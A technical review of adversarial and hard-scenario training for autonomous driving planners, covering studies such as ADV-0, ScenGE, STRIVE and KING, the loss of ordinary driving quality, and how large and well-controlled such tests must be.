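If the gains from retraining were only an artifact of log replay, they should shrink when other cars can respond. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tested this with ADV-0. Its adversary tries to lower the policy's total reward, which includes progress and comfort, and its generator keeps training as the policy improves. The researchers selected hard Waymo recordings by four criteria, including a time to collision below 0.4 seconds and unusually sharp braking, and ran reinforcement-learned policies through them with both replayed and responsive traffic.

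| Training | Near-miss rate, reactive traffic | Near-miss rate, log replay | Average minimum time to collision, reactive traffic | Average minimum time to collision, log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 89.5% | 85.1% | 0.59 s | 0.98 s |
| CAT | 83.0% | 75.4% | 0.83 s | 1.42 s |
| Heuristic attacks | 74.5% | 68.8% | 0.86 s | 1.60 s |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 0.99 s | 1.53 s |

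ADV-0 lowered the near-miss rate by 26 percentage points in reactive traffic and 24 in log replay, so the gain does not depend on other cars ignoring the ego vehicle. A near miss here means coming close without colliding, so a policy could also lower the rate by crashing instead. The longer times to collision make this unlikely, but the comparison does not include crash rates for these scenes. In the unselected recordings, policies trained without adversaries crashed in 20.9% of scenes, CAT policies in 18.3% and ADV-0 policies in 15.9%, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms.

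The same paper fine-tuned two planners that had first learned by imitation, whereas the CAT-style experiments described earlier trained policies from scratch. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. But the fine-tuning used reinforcement learning, so the planners did not learn by copying escape maneuvers, and it is unclear from the comparison whether the crash rates were measured in recorded or adversarial traffic.

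### What ScenGE measured on nuScenes

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* claims most directly that adversarial training transfers to real data. Its generator, ScenGE, starts from the description of a harmless scene. A language model with access to traffic regulations, driving-test questions and a list of typical pre-crash situations adds a threat, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. ScenGE then finds the four of ten background vehicles that matter most to the encounter and changes their paths to leave the ego vehicle less room and block its view.

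The resulting scenes made three reinforcement-learned policies crash in 82.0% of cases on average, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene. After adversarial training, one of these policies, which used the SAC algorithm, crashed in 3.1% of test scenes on unseen routes. This is the crash rate after training, although the paper describes it as a reduction of 3.1%, and the paper does not list the policy's earlier rate beside it.

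The reported rates for policies trained with five other generators range from 4.3% to 21.6%. All five figures exactly match the averages in ChatScene's paper, so ScenGE may have taken them from there instead of training and testing those policies again. If so, ScenGE's 1.2-point lead over ChatScene comes from comparing two separate experiments.

For the test on real data, the researchers hand-picked 140 nuScenes segments (2,700 images) with latent risks, such as a pedestrian standing at the roadside. They ran the policy on these images before and after adversarial training and measured the distance between its path and the human driver's. The distance was 21.7% smaller after training.

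This open-loop test measures similarity to a human driver. The paper doesn't describe any simulation in which the policy moved the car through these segments, and it doesn't report collision results for them. The main text doesn't explain how a policy trained in the CARLA simulator converts real camera images into a path, and it gives the improvement as a percentage without the distances.

A smaller distance from the human's recorded position isn't clearly safer in such scenes. Suppose the human passed the waiting pedestrian at a steady 10 metres per second. A policy that slowed to 8 metres per second in case the pedestrian stepped out would be 6 metres behind the human after three seconds, and that gap would count as error. The policy may well have become steadier or more accurate, but the result doesn't show that it would crash less in real traffic.

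### Training on hard recordings instead

Recordings of difficult traffic situations can also serve as training data. They require no generator, real drivers produced every movement, and each recording shows how a human driver got through the situation.

The early example comes from Waymo. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier predicted which segments would lead to a collision or near miss if one of the company's planners drove them in simulation. The researchers used its scores to pick out the hardest 10% and the hardest 1%, and trained policies on each set. Some policies only imitated the human driver. Others also learned by reinforcement, with a combined objective:

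$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

In the first term, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $R$ penalizes coming within one metre of another vehicle or the road edge. The second term rewards the policy $\pi$ for giving a high probability to the human's action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A failure in the table is any collision or departure from the road in log replay. Route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's.

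| Method | Training scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All | 9.74% ± 0.49 | 4.35% ± 0.27 | 99.0% ± 0.4 |
| Imitation | Hardest 10% | 5.79% ± 0.82 | 3.64% ± 0.31 | 98.1% ± 0.2 |
| Imitation | Hardest 1% | 7.66% ± 1.13 | 6.85% ± 0.65 | 94.1% ± 1.0 |
| Imitation and reinforcement | All | 3.72% ± 0.62 | 3.35% ± 0.31 | 95.3% ± 8.6 |
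| Imitation and reinforcement | Hardest 10% | 2.59% ± 0.31 | 2.81% ± 0.26 | 87.6% ± 0.6 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to an imitation-learned planner. Changing only the choice of training recordings, with no adversary or reward, prevented about 41% of failures in the hardest scenes and slightly improved driving in general. Concentrating on the hardest 1% was worse than using the hardest 10%, and raised failures across all scenes well above the original rate. The selection therefore has to include a good deal of ordinary driving, as KING's mixture of critical and regular data did.

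Adding reinforcement learning more than halved the remaining failures in the hardest scenes, but the combined policy covered only 87.6% of the distance the human drove. A policy that lags behind the recording is more likely to be in the way of a replayed car. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 of the combined policy's failures by cause, along with 40 from MGAIL, an imitation method that trains in closed loop. Replayed cars ran into the combined policy in 15 cases and into MGAIL in 6.

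Those crashes probably hide part of the benefit. When both methods trained on the hardest 10%, the combined policy failed 38% less often than MGAIL in the hardest scenes. If none of the crashes with replayed cars would have happened in real traffic, the two failure rates fall to about

$$2.59 \times \tfrac{25}{40} \approx 1.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4.21 \times \tfrac{34}{40} \approx 3.6\%,$$

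a difference of 55%. This is a rough upper estimate, because the sorted failures came from a mix of the hardest 1% and 10%, and some of those crashes may have been the policy's fault.

This approach requires a very large supply of recordings. The hardest 10% came to 400,000 training segments, while KING fine-tuned its planner on about 240 generated scenes. Small research teams may find it easier to run a generator than to collect so many recordings. A company with a fleet has more reason to try its recordings first, since in AdvSim hard recorded scenes improved P3 about three quarters as much as generated ones did. That is the only direct comparison among the studies discussed here, and it was open-loop.

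Several 2026 papers also use recorded scenes, although not all of them select hard ones. *DriveAnchor* fine-tunes a planner with rewards on a small set of existing logs. The planner's average closed-loop score on nuPlan rose from 74.27 to 74.74, and in a separate test it passed 215 more of the 21,082 cases than before, about 1%. *AXE* applies reinforcement learning to an imitation-learned planner in 1,761 recorded scenes, but freezes the original network and trains only a small number of added weights. *OPTED* uses DAgger-style fine-tuning with a teacher that reduces the need to render images. DriveAnchor's small gains suggest that a competent planner has less to learn from familiar recordings, though selecting harder scenes might have helped more.

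### No road trial so far

None of the papers found for this report describes driving an adversarially fine-tuned planner on public roads or testing one on a reconstruction of a real crash. Companies may have done either without publishing it.

ScenGE tested a real car on a closed road, staging two of its scenarios 15 times each at reduced speed. The car failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle in 11 trials, and failed to avoid a conflict with a scooter during a left turn in 9. These trials show that the scenarios are hard for a real vehicle, but they don't show that training on them helps, because the paper doesn't state that the car's software had trained on generated scenes.

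Bansal and colleagues drove a real car with an imitation-learned planner, but they had not trained the planner against adversaries. The closest evidence is a small closed-track trial by Luo and colleagues, which had mixed results.

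## What ordinary driving quality is lost?

Most of the studies found little loss in ordinary driving after retraining, and some found improvements, but few measured comfort or needless braking. The clearest trade-off appears in the experiment by Rempe and colleagues, who retuned the settings of a rule-based planner instead of training an imitation policy. They used grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per setting and keeps the best.

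### How STRIVE searches for crashes

STRIVE, their generator, adjusts the numbers from which a neural network produces the other vehicles' paths, 32 per vehicle. It minimizes several costs, of which the main one is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{i,t} \delta_t^i\, \lVert y_t^i - \hat{y}_t^{plan}\rVert^2, \qquad \delta_t^i = \frac{e^{-\lVert y_t^i - \hat{y}_t^{plan}\rVert}}{\sum_{j,s} e^{-\lVert y_s^j - \hat{y}_s^{plan}\rVert}}$$

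Here $y_t^i$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at time $t$, and $\hat{y}_t^{plan}$ is the network's estimate of the ego vehicle's position at that time under the planner. The weight $\delta_t^i$ is largest for the vehicle and time closest to a collision. A car 3 metres away gets about 1,100 times the weight of one 10 metres away, so the search selects an attacker without anyone choosing it in advance.

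Another penalty keeps each vehicle's numbers near values that are common in traffic. STRIVE relaxes this penalty for the likely attacker, because a network trained on collision-free recordings assigns a low probability to every collision. The search has no access to the planner's internals, so it runs the planner on the altered scene and corrects its estimate to match the result. STRIVE made the rule-based planner crash in 27.4% of the scenes it attacked, up from 1.2% before the attack.

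### Fewer generated crashes, more ordinary ones

The planner predicts how other vehicles will move along their lanes and estimates the collision probability of several paths for the ego vehicle. It picks the path that gets furthest while staying below a risk limit. Rempe and colleagues tried 432 combinations of the risk limit, the top speed (12.5 to 20 metres per second), the maximum acceleration (3 to 4.5 metres per second squared) and the details of the probability estimate. They kept the combination with the fewest collisions and used acceleration only to break ties, so comfort hardly affected the choice.

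The planner was first tuned on 800 regular scenes (unaltered nuScenes recordings) and then on regular and generated scenes together. The table gives results on held-out scenes.

| Tuning | Regular: collision rate | Generated: collision rate | Regular: forward acceleration (m/s²) | Generated: forward acceleration (m/s²) | Generated: impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% | 1.96 | 2.26 | 10.48 |
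| Both kinds, one set of settings | 6.0% | 51.4% | 2.29 | 2.50 | 13.88 |
| Extra emergency settings, learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 2.02 | 2.55 | 10.86 |
| Extra emergency settings, perfectly timed switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 1.96 | 2.39 | 10.40 |

Fine-tuning the planner on both generated and regular scenes prevented 17.2 collisions per 100 generated scenes but caused 1.4 more per 100 regular scenes. That increase doubled the rate of avoidable collisions in regular scenes, from 1.4% to 2.8%. This rate excludes the 3.2% of regular scenes in which the planner collided whatever its settings, partly because the replayed cars did not react to it.

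If a share $q$ of all driving resembled the generated scenes, the retuned planner would crash less overall only if

$$17.2\,q > 1.4\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 7.5\%.$$

Real traffic is far less dangerous than that. Log replay distorts both collision rates, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but slightly worse driving in common scenes can still outweigh a large gain in rare ones.

The retuned planner also accelerated 17% harder in regular scenes, and Rempe and colleagues describe it as too aggressive there. Its remaining crashes in generated scenes happened at higher speeds. Retuning must have made some of these crashes faster, which a collision rate doesn't show. If it had only prevented slow crashes and left the others at their old speeds, the prevented ones would have had to average about 0.3 metres per second, which is implausibly low.

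### Failures that no setting could fix

Rempe and colleagues then gave the planner a second set of settings for emergencies. A neural network selects which set to use based on the last two seconds of traffic. This brought the regular collision rate back to 4.6% and kept 14.3 points of the 17.2-point improvement in generated scenes. The percentages fit 24, 18 and 19 crashes in 35 generated test scenes, so the learned switch may have resulted in only one extra crash.

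A perfectly timed switch, which changed settings two seconds before the expected collision, had the same collision rates as the learned switch, so better recognition of danger would not have helped much. The planner could not change lanes, and most crashes with vehicles approaching head-on, from behind or from the front right happened under every combination of settings.

The table leaves out these impossible scenes and counts only generated scenes in which at least one combination avoided the crash. The emergency settings still failed in more than half of them. Dangerous scenes evidently place conflicting demands on a planner too, since a setting that avoids one crash can lead to another.

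### How a learned planner could get worse

The simplest way a learned planner can get worse is by forgetting. The same weights control all of its driving, so a change that fits the escape labels can also alter how it follows an empty road. This can happen even without adversaries. In the experiment by Seyam and colleagues, SparseDrive's average distance from the human path grew with all four sets of added scenes, including the recovery scenes, while DiffusionDrive's barely changed. The team trained SparseDrive's planning layers at a learning rate at least ten times as high as DiffusionDrive's, which may explain the difference, although the two planners also differ in design.

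A planner may also start braking for harmless traffic. Suppose a neighbouring car sits close to the lane marking in 2% of ordinary training samples, where the label is steady speed, and in half of the generated samples, where the label is braking. Suppose too that the planner, like AIM-BEV, can't see how fast the neighbour is moving and so can't tell these cases apart. If generated samples make up a share $s$ of the training data, the share of such neighbours labelled with braking is

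$$\frac{0.5\,s}{0.5\,s + 0.02\,(1-s)},$$

which is 34% for $s = 2\%$, 74% for $s = 10\%$ and 94% for $s = 40\%$. The L1 loss favours the majority label, so above a share of about 4% this planner would brake for every car near the marking. On a real road, hardly any of those cars would cut in. These numbers are invented, but they show why repeating generated scenes can teach false alarms along with escapes.

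A planner can learn a more general caution from unsolvable scenes, especially in reinforcement learning. Suppose overtaking a car gains 10 points for progress and a crash loses 100. Overtaking raises the expected score only if it ends in a crash less than one time in ten. If a fifth of the cars in training steer into the ego vehicle's side and leave it no escape, the policy scores highest by staying behind every car. If the attacks are solvable, it can learn to overtake and brake when necessary, which may bring the crash risk below one in ten. An imitation-learned planner receives no crash penalty, but it can learn the same caution from labels that show hard braking in unsolvable scenes.

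Finally, the planner may repeat a learned evasive maneuver where none is needed. A planner that learned to swerve around a car cutting in could also swerve for one that only drifts toward the lane marking, and hit someone in the next lane.

These problems affect the usual measures differently.

| Problem | Route completion | Comfort | Distance from human path | Ordinary collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
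| Forgetting | Falls if the planner leaves its route or gets stuck | Can worsen anywhere | Grows in many scenes | Can rise |
| Braking for harmless traffic | Falls if the test has a time limit | More hard braking | Grows near other vehicles | More hits from behind |
| General caution | Falls, sometimes sharply | May improve, because slow driving is smooth | Grows as the vehicle lags behind | Usually fall |
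| Needless swerving | Little change unless the vehicle leaves the road | More sideways acceleration | Grows a lot in a few scenes | More side collisions |

General caution is the easiest to mistake for success, since it can improve both comfort and collisions.

### The losses compared

The next table compares planners before and after training on generated scenes. For the reinforcement-learned policies, it instead compares policies trained without and with those scenes. The collision rates come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

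| Study and training | Kind of planner | Measure of driving quality | Without | With | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rempe and colleagues, both kinds of scene | Rule-based | Forward acceleration | 1.96 m/s² | 2.29 m/s² | 4.6% → 6.0% |
| Hanselmann and colleagues, critical data only | Imitation-learned | Route completion | 93.86% | 91.92% | 17.48% → 6.10% |
| Hanselmann and colleagues, mixed data | Imitation-learned | Route completion | 93.86% | 94.42% | 17.48% → 8.13% |
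| Seyam and colleagues, SparseDrive | Imitation-learned | Distance from human path | 0.609 m | 0.668 m | 0.094% → 0.088% |
| Seyam and colleagues, DiffusionDrive | Imitation-learned | Distance from human path | 0.574 m | 0.580 m | 0.079% → 0.071% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CAT | Reinforcement-learned | Route completion | 72.91% | 72.47% | 19.89% → 13.43% |
| Zhang and colleagues, rule-based attacks | Reinforcement-learned | Route completion | 72.91% | 62.42% | 19.89% → 15.61% |
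| Nie and colleagues, CAT | Reinforcement-learned | Route completion | 72% | 67% | 23% → 18% |
| Nie and colleagues, rule-based attacks | Reinforcement-learned | Route completion | 72% | 63% | 23% → 13% |
| Mei and colleagues, CAT | Reinforcement-learned | Route completion | 73.69% | 75.73% | 18.65% → 15.95% |
| Mei and colleagues, AlignADV | Reinforcement-learned | Route completion | 73.69% | 79.30% | 18.65% → 11.80% |

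Fine-tuning on the rule-based attacks reduces route completion most consistently, by 9 or 10 points in two separate experiments. CAT's effect on completion ranges from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 2, with spreads of 1.5 to 4 points, so it may not be consistent.

Route completion can also understate lost progress, because a crash ends the drive and preventing crashes therefore raises completion. If a crash cuts off half the route on average, the 6.5-point drop in crashes that Zhang and colleagues measured should have raised completion by about 3 points. It fell by 0.4 points instead, which suggests that the policy lost some progress in other ways, such as driving more slowly or leaving the road.

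These policies also drove poorly before fine-tuning. A planner that already drives well has less to gain from training on difficult scenes and more ordinary driving quality to lose.

The loss looks mild in the imitation results, but the tests were narrow. Hanselmann and colleagues compared the planners on routes through crowded junctions with staged conflicts, where caution is often right. They had tested the original planner on longer routes with lighter traffic, where needless braking would be easier to notice, but their retraining results don't include those routes. The mixed-data planner's route completion was also 1.2 points lower than that of the control, which was trained further on regular data alone.

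The open-loop averages reported by Seyam and colleagues could hide rare but serious errors. SparseDrive's average distance from the human path grew by 0.059 metres. That increase could come from small deviations everywhere or, much more dangerously, from a planned path that is 3 metres off in 2% of scenes.

### What happens to comfort and speed

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tracked comfort during training. It fine-tunes a diffusion planner on pairs of better and worse paths, with 1,500 pairs from natural driving and 162 from scripted dangerous scenes. In the cut-ins, the label's braking never exceeds 4 metres per second squared. In the invented cut-in, that would be enough for the ego vehicle to match its neighbour's speed with 1.5 metres to spare.

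The planner began with no comfort violations on natural driving. After two of the eight training epochs, it violated the comfort limits in 7 of 30 validation scenes, but by the end it had no violations in 500 scenes. A version trained with 500 dangerous pairs, about a quarter of the data, also finished with none. A team that picked an early version for its low collision rate might never have noticed the violations. A planner can also brake more often and still stay within the limits, so its driving may have changed even if it has no violations.

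Nie and colleagues report that, in recorded traffic, a reinforcement-learned policy trained with CAT drove 22% more slowly than one trained with SAGE. It also drove less smoothly, with 13% higher average jerk. CAT's basic reward counts progress and collisions, so it does little to encourage gentle braking.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports average speed alongside collision rate in both normal and adversarial traffic, so readers can check whether a policy avoids crashes by driving slowly. The paper's reward penalizes leaving the drivable area ten times as heavily as a collision, so training strongly favors braking over swerving off the road.

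Needless braking is easiest to measure in matched scenes with and without the hazard, as Luo and colleagues did with their pedestrian scenes.

### Which remedies work?

The best-supported way to preserve an imitation-learned planner's ordinary driving is to mix regular data into the fine-tuning set. Adding regular data to the critical data raised AIM-BEV's route completion by 2.5 points. But Rempe and colleagues also combined regular and generated scenes, and their planner got worse at ordinary driving because it used a single set of settings and could not treat the two differently. Mixed data can help only if the planner's input and design let it distinguish dangerous scenes from normal traffic.

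The most useful ordinary examples are probably those that closely resemble the dangerous ones. For a generated cut-in, the original log is one such example, since it has the same road and cars but no cut-in. Camera-based planners would also benefit from some harmless scenes rendered with the same video model as the dangerous ones. Seyam and colleagues mixed generated dangerous scenes with real ordinary footage, so their planners could have learned to react partly to the look of generated video.

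Freezing layers limits what retraining can damage. Seyam and colleagues froze the perception layers, so the planners' ability to detect other vehicles could not get worse, but the planning layers could still learn false alarms. The researchers did not train an unfrozen version for comparison. *To Route or to Adapt?* uses a related method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged.

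A separate emergency mode worked well for STRIVE's planner. Acceleration in regular scenes was only 3% higher with the learned switch than with a perfectly timed one, so false alarms did little harm. However, the switch was trained on more than 1,000 crashes from the same generator that produced its test scenes. It might miss an unfamiliar danger, and the planner would then face it with its ordinary settings. Lin and colleagues apply a similar idea to learned driving by adding networks that correct a planner's path without changing the planner.

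Solvability checks have some direct support in reinforcement learning. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, switching from CAT's attacks to solvable ones raised route completion in normal traffic by 2.1 points, though this is close to the spreads. Their check requires the expert to reach a minimum route completion, which excludes scenes it can survive only by stopping early. But the expert knows every vehicle's future and brakes to a halt for any predicted collision from the front or side. A policy trained on scenes where only such early braking works may still learn to brake too soon.

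Solvability checks like this also don't prevent false alarms, because a planner trained on a solvable cut-in can still learn to brake for every nearby vehicle. No imitation study discussed here trained the same planner with and without the unsolvable scenes.

Rating scenes by difficulty helps only if the ratings are updated as the policy changes. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, favouring scenes rated as hard in advance lowered route completion in normal traffic by about 3 points compared with random choice, while using AlignADV's regularly updated predictions raised it by 1.5. AlignADV also starts with no new attacks and steadily raises their frequency until, halfway through training, nine in ten episodes trigger one. Mei and colleagues didn't test this schedule separately, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

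The closest evidence for imitation learning comes from Luo and colleagues, who got a small open-loop gain by updating the difficulty of their pedestrian scenes after each round.

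## How large and how well controlled must a test be?

Many of the improvements described so far are based on a few dozen crashes. Tests of that size can detect a large drop in crashes on dangerous scenes, but not the small rise in crashes in ordinary driving that would cancel the benefit.

### What KING's crash counts can establish

The next table gives the crash counts that fit the percentages Hanselmann and colleagues report for two fine-tuned versions of AIM-BEV, assuming 56 held-out KING scenarios.

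A crash rate measured on $n$ scenarios is an estimate of the planner's rate over many more scenarios of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around it, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Wilson's formula works well for small counts:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

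Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $z = 1.96$.

| Test | Fine-tuning data | Crashes | Crash rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out KING | Regular | 32 of 56 | 57% | 44% to 69% |
| Held-out KING | Critical | 16 of 56 | 29% | 18% to 41% |
| Town10 | Regular | 16 of 82 | 20% | 12% to 29% |
| Town10 | Critical | 5 of 82 | 6% | 3% to 13% |

If the two planners had driven separate samples of scenarios, the interval for the difference between them would run from about 10 to 44 points on the KING scenarios and from 3 to 24 points in Town10. The critical data probably helped in both tests, but the benefit in Town10 could be small or very large.

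Both planners drove the same 82 routes, so a better comparison looks only at routes where exactly one of them crashed. If the planners were equally safe, either would be equally likely to be the one that crashed on each of these routes. At one extreme, all five crashes of the planner fine-tuned on critical data happened on routes where the other planner also crashed. That leaves 11 routes, all in its favour, and the chance of a split at least that lopsided in either direction is about 0.001. At the other extreme, the planners never crashed on the same route, the split is 16 to 5, and the chance is about 0.03. Determining which case is closer to the truth would require the outcomes for each route, not just the totals.

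The planner fine-tuned on a mixture of critical and regular data had the best driving score, but the evidence for it is weaker. It crashed about seven times per run, and the same calculation gives a chance between 0.004 and 0.09, depending on the overlap.

### A hundred drives through one scene

Since each planner drove the 82 Town10 routes three times, it is tempting to put $n = 246$ into the formula, which would narrow the regular-data planner's interval to between 15% and 25%. But a planner that crashes at a junction once will often crash there again, so the second and third drives add little information about other junctions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes on the same route, then $n$ routes driven $m$ times each are worth about

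$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent drives. With $\rho = 0$ this is 246, and with $\rho = 1$ it is 82. The regular-data planner crashed 16 times in every run, which is what one would see if it crashed on the same 16 routes each time.

The 56 held-out KING scenarios may also contain fewer than 56 independent situations. Hanselmann and colleagues allowed no starting position to appear in both the training and the test set, which suggests that some scenarios shared a starting position.

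The problem is much larger on NeuroNCAP, the closed-loop test behind the best camera-based results. *NeuroNCAP* builds its scenarios from 14 recorded sequences and runs each one 100 times, with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) reports 20 safety-critical scenes. The 2,000 drives per planner in *CriticalScenes* are therefore probably 20 scenes driven 100 times each.

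SparseDrive's collision rate after retraining in that study was 28.2%. With 2,000 independent drives, the uncertainty would be about ±2 percentage points. It would be about ±14 points with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, and about ±20 with $\rho = 1$. The true correlation may be high. Before retraining, DiffusionDrive crashed in exactly 50.0% of the side-collision drives that Seyam and colleagues analysed, which is the rate we would see if it always crashed in half of the side scenes and never in the others.

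If every scene were all or nothing in this way, SparseDrive's fall from 52.7% to 28.2% in *CriticalScenes* would amount to about five scenes out of 20. Even if no scene got worse, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The 15.8-point fall that Seyam and colleagues measured would amount to about three scenes. Real outcomes are less extreme, so the evidence is stronger than this, but even thousands of drives can't make up for having too few scenes.

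A better analysis treats the scene as the unit. It averages the drives within each scene, subtracts the result after retraining from the result before, and measures how much these differences vary between scenes. *MOVER* (2026), a study of a planner that gives different weights to different parts of a traffic scene, does this for distances from the human path on nuScenes. It repeatedly draws 150 scenes with replacement from the 150 in the validation set and recalculates the average difference each time. The spread of those averages gives the confidence interval.

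NeuroNCAP would still not be a representative sample of traffic, because its designers chose the scenes by hand. They consider a planner unsafe if it can't handle all of them. The test is more like a driving exam, and a planner that now fails fewer scenes has improved on that exam.

### Running a test again, training again

The spread after a ± sign can show variation across evaluation seeds or across training seeds. An evaluation seed sets the randomness of the test, such as how the simulated traffic moves, while a training seed sets the randomness of learning, such as the order in which the network sees its examples. Hanselmann and colleagues used three evaluation seeds with one trained network. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned each planner three times.

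Evaluation seeds are still useful because the simulator adds noise. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) found that CARLA could not reproduce a result exactly, and *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that CARLA outcomes vary even when the traffic seed stays fixed. Repeating the test measures this noise, but it can't show whether another fine-tuning run would work equally well.

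Training can add a lot of variation. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that across 12 training runs of the same imitation-learned driving model, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42% depending on the random seed. Starting from weights already trained on ordinary photographs reduced this variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Fine-tuning starts from a complete driving network, so its results may vary less, but this would need checking in the kind of traffic where crashes happen.

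Some policies are more sensitive to the training seed than others. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained imitation-learned policies for a robot arm and separated the variation between training seeds from the chance variation between trials. Four copies of the SmolVLA policy, trained on the same 50 demonstrations, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials. Copies of another policy, ACT, trained on the same amount of data, differed no more than would be expected by chance. A team that trained SmolVLA only once before and once after a change could easily have mistaken the effect of a lucky seed for an improvement.

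With three training runs, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus about 2.5 times the standard deviation. On the targeted scenes of Seyam and colleagues, the interval for the collision rate is 10 to 14% for SparseDrive and 8 to 31% for DiffusionDrive. Each interval lies below that planner's original rate (28.0% for SparseDrive and 37.5% for DiffusionDrive), so a lucky training seed probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the DiffusionDrive interval is wide enough that "roughly halved" could mean anything from a modest improvement to a very large one.

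Three runs are also too few to show which method is better by counting wins. *MOVER* beat both of its controls in all three pairs of runs on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, by one to five routes each time. But if two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all three pairs a quarter of the time. With six pairs, the chance of one method winning them all would fall to about 3%.

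The spreads in the two main imitation studies leave out some of the uncertainty.

| Source of variation | In the KING spreads? | In the spreads of Seyam and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise when the same network drives again | Yes | Yes, mixed with training noise |
| Randomness in fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Which scenes are in the test | No | No |
| Which crashes the generator found for training | No | No |

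To measure the last of these, researchers would have to rerun the generator to produce a new training set, then fine-tune on it. This would take Seyam and colleagues about 100 GPU-hours per planner.

### Four controls and what each one excludes

A large test can still measure the wrong thing. Fewer crashes after retraining have several possible explanations, and each of these controls excludes one.

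| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| The same amount of fine-tuning on regular data | More training, or a change of driving style, prevented the crashes |
| An equal budget of hard data made without an adversarial search | Any difficult scenes would have worked as well |
| A re-attack with at least the original search budget | The planner avoids the old attacks but is as easy to crash as before |
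| A test with a second generator | The planner learned the habits of one generator |

The regular-data control has to use the same number of training steps, learning rate and trainable layers as the adversarial fine-tuning. The size of the control's effect is hard to predict. In MOVER, matched fine-tuning on regular data raised the original planner's success rate on Bench2Drive from 87.7% to only 88.2%, while in KING the same kind of control reduced crashes on the held-out scenarios by 43%.

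In the hard-data control, "equal budget" can mean an equal number of scenes or equal computing time. Seyam and colleagues matched the number of scenes, but their search for attacks took another 30 GPU-hours, enough to render about 21 more scripted scenes. Their comparison therefore shows which type of scene is more useful per scene. An engineer with limited computing time would need a comparison of 50 targeted scenes with about 71 scripted ones.

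The re-attack needs a full search budget because a weak search makes any planner look safe. Given 180 seconds per route, KING crashed the original AIM-BEV in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 66.7% for random search and 29.6% for Bandit-TD, which estimates gradients by trial and error. A team that attacked with KING before retraining and Bandit-TD afterwards would report a 53-point improvement even if the planner had not changed. Cutting KING's own search short would have a similar effect. Reporting how many avoidable crashes the search had found after each minute also helps, since a retrained planner may take longer to crash.

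### How many scenes are enough?

The answer depends on the size of the change. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent scenes for each planner is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Change in collision rate | Scenes for each planner |
|---|---|
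| 28.0% to 12.2% | About 100 |
| 20% to 15% | About 900 |
| 4.6% to 6.0% | About 4,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The first row shows SparseDrive's improvement in the study by Seyam and colleagues, and the third shows the rise in ordinary collisions that Rempe and colleagues found after retuning their rule-based planner. Testing both planners on the same scenes can reduce these numbers, and repeating similar scenes increases them.

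A large benefit in dangerous scenes is therefore much easier to detect than a small harm in ordinary ones, even when the harm matters more. A study that runs the same modest number of scenes of each kind will tend to detect the benefit but not the harm.

A common version of the nuScenes collision rate checks each of 5,119 samples one, two and three seconds ahead, so *MOVER* calculates that one additional collision changes the rate by 0.0065 percentage points. The paper's own method had 18 such collisions and its control had 29, a reduction of more than a third. But a difference this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time even if all the collisions were independent. They aren't, because one bad plan can collide at several of the three moments and neighbouring samples come from the same scene. *MOVER* therefore treats its collision results as inconclusive.

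If Seyam and colleagues counted collisions the same way, SparseDrive's change from 0.094% to 0.088% on nuScenes is a difference of one collision.

### Weighing a rare gain against a common loss

A break-even calculation like the one for Rempe and colleagues' planner shows how small an ordinary loss would cancel SparseDrive's gain. Suppose 0.03% of encounters with other traffic are critical, and retraining lowers the collision rate in them from 28.0% to 12.2%, as it did for SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP. Over all encounters, the gain is

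$$0.0003 \times (0.280 - 0.122) \approx 0.000047,$$

or about 0.005 percentage points. In a million encounters, 300 are critical, and crashes in these fall from 84 to about 37. If the collision rate in the other 999,700 rises from 0.100% to 0.105%, the planner has about 50 additional crashes, and the whole benefit is gone.

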